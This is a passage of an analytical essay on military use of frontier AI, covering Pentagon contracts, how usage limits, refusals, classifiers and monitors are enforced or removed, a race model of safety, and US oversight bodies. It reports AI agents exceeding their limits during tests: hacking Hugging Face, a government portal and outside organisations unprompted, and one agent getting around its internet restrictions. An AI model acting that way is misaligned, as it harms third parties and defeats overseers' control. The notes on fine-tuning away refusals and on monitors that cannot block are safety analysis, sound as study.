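OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It announced limits on the same subjects, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Intercept concluded that the wording still allows any use the government considers legal.

The announcement and The Intercept's reading can both be accurate. A contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance does not stop an agency from buying location records in bulk if its lawyers consider the purchase legal. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, argued that existing law is inadequate for AI surveillance. A contract limit defined by that law has the same gaps. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would apply even where no law did.

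This is probably why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits within days of rejecting Anthropic's, though it may also have wanted a replacement badly enough to make concessions. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei, who had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, dismissed the technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Outsiders cannot easily check his claim because OpenAI has published only part of its contract. In the version for classified networks, the government blacked out all the text under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models".

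The disputed clause about "minimal refusal rates" appears in a document labelled P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. Several facts suggest the document was final. The Intercept had asked for signed contracts only, the document is not marked as a draft, and a separate paper shows that both sides agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both call the document a draft, and the government lawyer who initially confirmed that it was the executed contract later retracted that. Two versions with the same number could explain all of this. The government promised to release the correct version but did not say when. Until it does, the clause is good evidence of what someone at the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't reliably show what OpenAI accepted.

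A customer can have legitimate reasons to ask for fewer refusals. Heidy Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards, and it could. But the CDC also needed a model that refused less, because scientists who study dangerous diseases ask questions that a public chatbot should turn down. Whether the request is concerning depends on which refusals the supplier removes, and the surviving text does not list them.

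### How a limit can hold

Anthropic's two limits depended on a contract. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A contract also applies on an isolated network, but the company cannot complain about a breach until it learns of it. It would usually have to hear from an insider, who might be committing a crime by disclosing classified information. The contract still has some effect, because military lawyers read it and an official who ignores it takes a personal risk.

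A developer can set a more durable limit by training a model to refuse certain requests, because the refusals are in the weights and go wherever the weights go, including onto a network with no outside connection. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, covering topics such as privacy and political freedom.

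Claude Gov has no switch that blocks mass surveillance, but training that favours privacy might lead it to refuse some of the requests involved. This explains how one court could call the limits purely contractual while the other said that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Such refusals are unpredictable, and might stop an analyst with a legitimate task but let through an illegal programme split into routine-looking tasks. A customer who holds the weights can also retrain the model, and researchers have shown that a short round of extra training can remove most refusals.

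A developer can also add classifiers to a model, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers and can block them. The public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. On an isolated network, a classifier works only while the customer leaves it on, and it goes out of date unless someone brings in a new version.

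OpenAI has kept more technical control than Anthropic. It says it manages the safety software on its classified service itself, so it may be able to block a request that Anthropic would never have known about. By the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, OpenAI is therefore a greater risk than Anthropic, because it can do more to change how its product behaves during a war. The Pentagon has not designated OpenAI, which suggests that it objected less to a supplier having technical control than to a supplier claiming the right to set limits on military use.

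Company engineers with security clearances can work inside a closed network, as OpenAI's agreement provides. They may notice misuse that no software would flag, such as a planning office that approves every target the model suggests. But they see only what their hosts show them and may not be free to tell their managers about it. An engineer who keeps objecting may also lose access.

On a fully isolated network, trained refusals are the safeguard most likely to remain in place. Cleared staff can still play a role if the customer lets them in, and a contract mostly gives officials a reason to be careful. Classifiers are the easiest to remove. None of these would reliably stop a determined agency, which could always switch to an open-weight model. A company's most effective power is to withhold its next model, as Anthropic did. That works only while its models are clearly better than those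 of competitors who accept the customer's terms, and the Pentagon needed about half a year to replace Claude.

### What a Chinese company could do

A Chinese developer has the same technical tools as an American one but far fewer ways to make the military accept them. The PLA can install an open-weight model without signing a contract and can train away any refusals. A licence that banned military use would do little to stop the PLA, whose researchers adapted Meta's Llama even though its licence prohibited military use. A developer that wanted to limit the PLA would have to keep its best model closed, and would then lose the foreign users it gains by giving models away.

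Keeping a model closed might not let a Chinese company limit military use for long, because the law requires the company to assist state intelligence work and lets the state requisition what it needs in wartime. American law also gives the government some power to compel companies, and Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But Anthropic could describe that threat to reporters and prepare to fight it, while a Chinese executive who published the PLA's demands could go to prison for revealing state secrets.

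Chinese courts also offer companies little protection. Companies can sue government agencies, but the Administrative Litigation Law bars suits over acts of state in national defence. No Chinese judge could issue a ruling like Lin's against the Central Military Commission. The Party also controls the courts. Jack Ma's stock offering was halted after he criticized regulators, which showed executives the risk of public criticism.

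A Chinese company can still resist quietly by saying that its engineers are too busy, that it is short of chips, or that a military contract would put it on an American blacklist and ruin its business abroad. These excuses would often be true, which makes them safer to use. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia's chips suggests that technical objections can sometimes prevail over official wishes. If a company used such an excuse to deny the PLA a model, outsiders would probably see only that the PLA had bought a different one.

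## Does military involvement speed up the race?

A company that turns down military work still has to compete with companies that accept it. Critics fear that military involvement intensifies this competition and leaves developers less time for safety. Supporters answer that a military can protect a careful developer's lead, and that a developer with a secure lead can take its time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model that can represent both claims. The paper was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, years before any military was buying language models.

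### A model of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

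A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let *D* be the leader's advantage. If the leader works at safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, because that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent when

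*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* = *D*/*e*. The leader will choose this level of safety, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. If it took more precautions, the follower would find it worthwhile to gamble and overtake. If it took fewer, it would add risk without improving its chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, though they do not write out the equation for indifference.

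If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though neither team's ability to build AI has changed.

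Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all possible leads. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their formula gives two teams a 42% chance of disaster at *e* = 0.5 and 67% at *e* = 1. With five teams at *e* = 1, the chance is 83%.

### What a military changes in the model

Military involvement could raise enmity, meaning how bad each side thinks it would be to lose. A company that loses a commercial race loses customers, but it can usually copy the winner and try again. If both militaries expect the winner's AI to decide wars, losing could mean living under a rival's threats permanently, which is much closer to a disaster. Each side would then accept more risk to avoid coming second.

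Military involvement could also lengthen the lead. If counterintelligence officers stop a spy from copying an AI system's weights, the follower has to do the work itself. In the model, the lead must grow in proportion to enmity to keep safety constant. If enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the lead must double from 0.2 to 0.4 to keep safety at 0.4. Security would therefore have to improve a great deal to offset a large rise in hostility.

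The model also gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the leading American companies, because fewer teams mean less risk in it. Going from five teams to two at full enmity would reduce the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%.

The effect of secrecy is less obvious. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, two teams at full enmity have a 50% chance of disaster instead of 67%. A follower that knows it is close behind has a strong reason to take risks, and a leader that knows this has to cut its precautions. Military classification helps by hiding progress, but intelligence agencies try to find out how far rivals have got. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement to slow down.

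The model does not fully fit the United States and China because it assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other. OpenAI is presumably less hostile to Google than the Pentagon is to the PLA. Of the leader's rivals, only the runner-up affects how careful the leader can be. Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, so the runner-up is almost certainly another American company. Keeping secrets from China does not increase the leader's advantage over that company, and hostility towards China does not make that company take more risks. Chinese developers would set the leader's pace only if the American companies merged or slowed down together. Military rivalry is therefore most likely to matter when American companies want to stop racing one another.

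The model also does not include time. Teams in it cannot raise their capability by spending more, so it predicts how carefully they work but not when any of them finishes. A developer might finish a year sooner if a government gave it twice as many chips, and the model would not show this.

Finally, the model assumes that safety always reduces speed. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the LessWrong forum, suggested that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. This is true of weapons, since no commander wants a drone that fires on its own side. But an army could insist on that kind of reliability and still neglect the danger of losing control of a much more capable system. The discussion also includes a proposal to add a government regulator to the model, which is closer to the role a military would have if it checked AI systems before release.

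### Threatening a rival's project

Armed forces might slow the race without taking part in AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI if each were able to sabotage the other's project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time.

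A state that thinks its rival is about to build an AI capable of overpowering it has a strong reason to stop the project. AI projects are also easy to damage. A spy on the staff could corrupt a training run, hackers could shut down a data centre's power or cooling, and a missile could destroy the building. If both governments know this, neither gains much from racing to build superintelligence, because the other would wreck the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe this as a form of deterrence that "may soon exist between major powers" and suggest how to keep it stable. They say they are not advocating attacks.

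Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger of such an attack is a reason not to start a race, while MAIM relies on the same danger to prevent one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy because both sides would slow down, but raises the serious objections that threats of sabotage can escalate into war and that deterrence would probably delay AI progress rather than halt it for good. Deterrence would also become more dangerous if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other sabotage, because a rival's only remaining threat would then be a missile strike.

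That last objection creates a problem for anyone who wants both deterrence and the security Aschenbrenner recommends. His measures would protect an American lead, but they would also take away China's milder ways of stopping the project, leaving Beijing to choose in a crisis between bombing a data centre and doing nothing.

A government would also struggle to know when to carry out the threat, because a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one. It could attack an ordinary business on a false alarm, or wait for proof and act too late.

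Partly successful sabotage could increase the risk because, in the race model, setting the leader back shortens its lead. If the lead, *D*, fell from 0.2 to 0.1 at enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The attack would presumably raise enmity as well. Deterrence reduces the risk only if it persuades both sides not to race.

### Who is paying for speed

The Pentagon appears to provide only a small share of the money for American AI development, which suggests that it isn't driving that development. Private funding for AI in the United States reached $285 billion in 2025, according to a New York Times report recounted by the Greek news site enikos.gr. The four prototype agreements that the Pentagon signed that year are worth at most $800 million together, or about 0.3% of that sum. The comparison is rough, because the $285 billion covers every kind of AI company and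 the $800 million leaves out classified deals and much else. But even if the Pentagon were secretly paying the frontier developers ten times as much, the total would equal only about 3% of private funding.

A military can speed up development without paying for it, by giving politicians a reason to remove obstacles. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made an argument of this kind in November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), he said that the best protection against foreign AI is for American laboratories to keep "their substantial lead", and called them "our shield against SI" ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI). He was talking mainly about cyberattacks, and he wanted the laboratories to have the best chips and "smart policy".

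In the race model, the leader uses its whole advantage to take more precautions, but Bessent wants the companies to preserve their advantage by innovating faster. A lead protects the public as the model describes only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to take more precautions.

In China, the state pays for more of the work, but its leaders seem to want practical uses of AI rather than AGI. In February, Xi visited a technology park outside Beijing and watched robotic hands thread a needle, according to the New York Times report. He wants AI in factories, hospitals and classrooms, partly because China's population is ageing and shrinking and robots could replace retiring workers. The government has said that AI tools should reach 90% of Chinese society by 2030, but it has not explained how it will measure that.

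This priority is older than ChatGPT. In 2014 Xi told China's scientific academies about a report that had predicted China would become the world's largest market for robots. He wanted China to be the leading manufacturer too. Soon afterwards Pan Yunhe, an AI researcher and vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, assembled a team to plan a long-term strategy. Parts of the 2017 national AI plan use almost the same wording as a paper by Pan, who had argued that AI could help with problems such as pollution and inequality. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 surprised Chinese researchers because they had concentrated less than the Americans on large language models. If China's army had been racing to AGI, the country would probably have focused more on these models.

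Economists estimate that Chinese state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or less than $8 billion a year on average. In 2025 the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more. Some of this money helps the developers of frontier models, and so does the free computing power that the city government offers companies in the park Xi visited. The military is also involved, since the park's showroom includes chips designed for nuclear missiles, but those chips have little to do with training language models.

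This reporting agrees with what Chan told Congress, and it is fairly convincing evidence of what China's leaders publicly say they want. It is weaker evidence of what companies want. DeepSeek's founder wants AGI whatever Xi's priorities are. In February 2025, Xi told him and other technology executives to "unify their thinking" and "serve the country". Xi could also change his mind quickly if he decided the United States was about to get a decisive weapon.

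### The pauses of 2026

Companies in an all-out race should be unable to stop. In the summer and autumn of 2026 several of them did, for a while.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. The agents also got into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organisations during tests, suspended its riskier training environments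 for several weeks.

Some executives wanted the whole industry to slow down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate. Altman agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

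The pauses show that competition leaves the developers some room to stop work. OpenAI stopped while its rivals kept working, which a team in a very close race could not risk. But the pauses were short and followed accidents that the companies could hardly ignore. If the American lead over China is four months, a two-week pause uses up about an eighth of it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its largest run.

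They are weaker evidence about the Pentagon's influence. The pause happened even though OpenAI was one of the Pentagon's main suppliers in August, when the military was moving its classified work off Claude and had good reason to want a dependable replacement. But a model already installed on a military network keeps working while its developer stops training the next one, so a short pause does the Pentagon very little harm. A year-long pause would be a much better test, because the Pentagon's models would go out of date while Chinese developers caught up.

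President Trump has made a long pause less likely. VOA reported that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said that "we have to be careful". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted his long-standing argument that regulation would help China lead the race. His administration has kept trying to slow China's progress. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump also wants more data centres built in the United States.

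Trump's argument would work in much the same way if the Pentagon had never signed a contract with an AI company. It depends on rivalry with China, which includes trade and prestige as well as weapons. Military involvement could still strengthen the argument if officers also opposed a pause.

### What the two governments have agreed

On the day he returned to the White House press room from Asia, Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ called the announcement a new move for Trump. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

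Agreements between the United States and China could lower the enmity in the race model or allow both sides to take precautions without falling behind, but their agreements so far do little of either.

The clearest commitment is still the Biden-Xi statement of November 2024, published by both governments, on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. It concerns only that decision, which very few people can make, so both sides know what it covers.

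Regular talks on AI began in September 2026, when the two countries held their first dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

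An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure the way OpenAI's agents got into websites. Neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu pointed out that the channel's value will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the September talks as part of the trade negotiations. Officials from the treasury or a commerce ministry may not know whether their own military's hackers carried out an intrusion, or may not be allowed to say.

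Bessent set out plans for the November talks in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents while continuing to compete. The shared testing methods could matter more than the channel in the long run. If Chinese and American engineers agreed on how to tell whether a model was dangerous, each government would more readily believe the other when it said it had stopped a training run for safety.

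Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next session of the two countries' formal AI dialogue, but it is unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day.

The Shenzhen meeting also appears to have produced an agreement on military AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also described a narrower promise in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

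The narrower version of the promise would change almost nothing, because hardly any government would want to launch a major operation without a human decision. A president could still approve a bombing campaign and then let an AI choose every target. The broader version would require a person to take part in each of the thousands of smaller decisions that follow, including those in which the PLA and the Pentagon hope AI will save time.

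No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, found that the Chinese foreign ministry was vaguer than Bessent, saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioning no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Until the governments publish something, the agreement is Bessent's account of a conversation, and is weaker than the 2024 statement even though it covers more.

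None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent told CNBC that human control of military operations has "nothing to do with competition". The agreements might make an accidental war less likely, but limiting the race would require something like a cap on training runs that inspectors could check. Chan told The Straits Times that "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

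Chan also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. This fits the race model, in which a leader can be more cautious when it is further ahead. It suggests that supporters are right that an American government that thought China had caught up might be less interested in guardrails. But one impressive Chinese release could end that confidence, so it is a fragile basis for cooperation.

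### Telling a military race from a commercial one

Most of what is visible today fits both a commercial race and a military one. In either race, companies would buy as many chips as possible, hide their methods and release models quickly. The best evidence comes from cases where commercial and military interests conflict.

Anthropic's loss of the Pentagon as a customer in February 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment so far. Anthropic had Mythos ready by about April, and investors paid $81.3 billion for its shares in November, whereas the company should have slowed down if military demand were driving its work. Mythos is weak evidence because it was probably in training before the break. The share sale is better evidence because private investors were willing to finance a frontier developer that the Pentagon had publicly called a risk.

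A joint pause would be a stronger test. If the leading American companies agreed to stop training larger models for six months, a purely commercial race would lose most of the pressure to keep training them, although Chinese companies would still gain customers. If the Pentagon then paid one of the American companies to continue, or the president used the Defense Production Act to order it to, the race would have become military.

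A fall in investment would also help show what drives the race. If a developer could no longer afford its next training run, a commercial race would slow down. If a government then paid for the run without expecting to sell the result, it would be seeking military or political advantage. The Chinese state already supports companies that lose money, so the evidence there would need to be more specific, such as priority access to scarce chips for training a model that was never sold or released online, especially if the PLA received the model.

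## Does military involvement improve or weaken safety oversight?

A developer willing to slow down for safety still has to find out whether its model is dangerous. In June 2026 the US government assigned part of this testing to the NSA, a Pentagon agency that itself uses frontier models. The NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no civilian tester does, but it works in secret and for a department that wants the newest models quickly.

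### What the NSA tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. That spring, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had worried banks, utilities and governments. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that Mythos had helped prompt the White House to consider reviewing models before release.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns only cyber risks. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for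 up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

Suppose a new model turns out to be very good at breaking into the software that controls water pumps. Under the order, officials would learn this up to a month before the first outside partners got the model. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, which could use that time to get the pump software repaired. But the company would still decide whether to release the model, because the order does not require anyone to delay a release and explicitly rules out using the programme to create a licence or permit for new models.

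An earlier draft of the executive order called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is enough to run prepared tests but may be too short to investigate a surprising result.

The tests also leave out most of what safety researchers worry about. The order does not mention biological weapons or models that deceive their developers. A test of hacking ability shows what a model can do when asked, but not what it will do unprompted. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. He warned that a tester who checks only the final result can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

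Developers and researchers may see the NSA's assessments "as appropriate", but the order provides for no public report. The White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on 4 August to discuss the programme's framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. They have reason to be, because a start-up cannot easily prepare for a test whose rules only its largest competitors have seen.

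Outsiders also do not know which companies take part. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary programme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join or the criteria are too narrow. However, companies may feel less free to decline than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but did not name the legal authority for this. The case shows that the government can stop a model whether or not the order gives it that power. Developers have also seen Hegseth try to cut Anthropic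 off from military suppliers, and may hesitate to refuse a request from part of his department.

Participation could give the NSA some influence over how companies build their models. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join to face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. A tester who asks why a model is so good at writing attack code could easily go on to suggest that the company remove some of that code from its training data. The NSA would then be supervising development, as it did with IBM's cipher in the 1970s, but to a lesser degree. So far this is only a possibility.

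### The civilian testers

The government already had an office that tested frontier models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name in June 2025. Its main testing job was to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, including hacking and chemical and biological dangers, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

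In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that developers also gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards and that the agreements allowed classified testing. Testing these versions helps show what a thief or a determined user could get from a model after disabling its refusals.

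CAISI was therefore doing much of what the June order describes. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says some administration officials complained about this overlap. It also says White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI kept evaluating models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

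By November CAISI was still not publishing and had no permanent head. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that one director lost the job within days in April and that his successor resigned after a few months. The first director had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with the company. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government has also renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

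The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and prominence, but critics feared that officials might soften its findings to please the technology industry.

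This does not prove that the armed forces weakened CAISI. The known instructions came from civilians in the White House, and the centre was short of staff and computing power well before June. But Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating models. They got one just as CAISI, the main civilian tester, stopped publishing, so the public now learns less about American models than it did in the spring.

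OpenAI has lobbied to give CAISI more resources and responsibility. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the company supports federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI. OpenAI may think that civilians are better at this testing. It also has a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, a small office that cannot stop a release, to an intelligence agency that might decide a model is too dangerous.

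### The Super Intelligence Force and the Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would check whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary.

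These promises address accidents like the Hugging Face break-in but do much less about deliberate misuse by a customer. If an agency ordered a system for tracking protesters and the system tracked them accurately, an auditor could truthfully report that it worked as its designers intended.

Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, in a post that presented it as the next step after the Accord. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, who oversees all the American intelligence agencies. One of its three vice chairs is the Pentagon's Emil Michael. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* identifies the other two as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the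 Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and is a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members.

The White House has not published the task force's charter, but reporters obtained a copy. According to Hindustan Times, the task force will study risks to banking, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The military's own use of AI is not among the reported subjects, although a serious study of civil liberties would have to consider how intelligence agencies use AI. The task force's report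 is due within 120 days, which would be 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement.

Clayton has said the government should be "the cop on the beat". In October, MeriTalk (2026) quoted him as saying a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. His office had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. He also said the government must make sure the companies act on the Accord. The Associated Press found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor this.

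A duty to report incidents would probably be the task force's most useful proposal, because OpenAI and Anthropic now largely decide for themselves when to disclose what their agents have done. But the task force can only recommend such a duty. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* relayed a Politico report that several influential Republican senators had not known about the task force in advance, which could make it harder to get a law through Congress. Congress is also considering its own bills, including the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, which would put federal oversight of frontier AI into law and includes the words "independent evaluation" in its full title.

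### A buyer that also oversees

In the same week that Trump gave the NSA its testing role, he told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which he signed on 5 June, directs them to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the NSA itself was still using Anthropic's models.

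The military might judge a model it wants too leniently, since a finding that the model is dangerous could delay its arrival on military networks. But the military can also use a model that is never released to the public. If tests showed that a model was extremely good at hacking, the NSA could urge the developer to withhold it from the public while the agency's own hackers kept using it. Safety would be a good reason to withhold the model, but outsiders could not tell whether it was the real one. This kind of exclusive access also worries people who think AI could make a coup easier.

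An agency that both attacks and defends networks, as the NSA does, has to weigh each software flaw's value for spying against the danger to everyone else, and it will sometimes keep the flaw secret. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly used it to spy for more than five years without telling Microsoft. It warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many users had not installed it when the tool was published and criminals and foreign spies began using it. The WannaCry attack that May used EternalBlue to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, and it disrupted British hospitals. A model that finds thousands of flaws would force the NSA to choose between secrecy and disclosure far more often.

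Emil Michael, who in March wrote the memo that described Anthropic as an unacceptable risk, now helps lead the group that will recommend standards for Anthropic and its competitors. He may be fair. But a federal judge has found that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and a company that disagrees with Michael about a contract might reasonably fear that the disagreement will affect how officials judge its next model.

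The task force's leaders also want the companies they oversee to move quickly. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high," as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). An official who believes this will find it hard to recommend a long delay, even without a contract at stake.

Congress dealt with a comparable conflict in nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian reactors and regulated their safety. Critics came to think that the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

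The US Navy is a good counterexample to the claim that military involvement weakens safety oversight. A single organisation, Naval Reactors, oversees the design, operation and safety of the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, and the Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. Sailors live a few metres from the reactors, so an accident would harm the Navy's own people first. The director also serves for eight years, long enough to outlast most of the people who might press for shortcuts.

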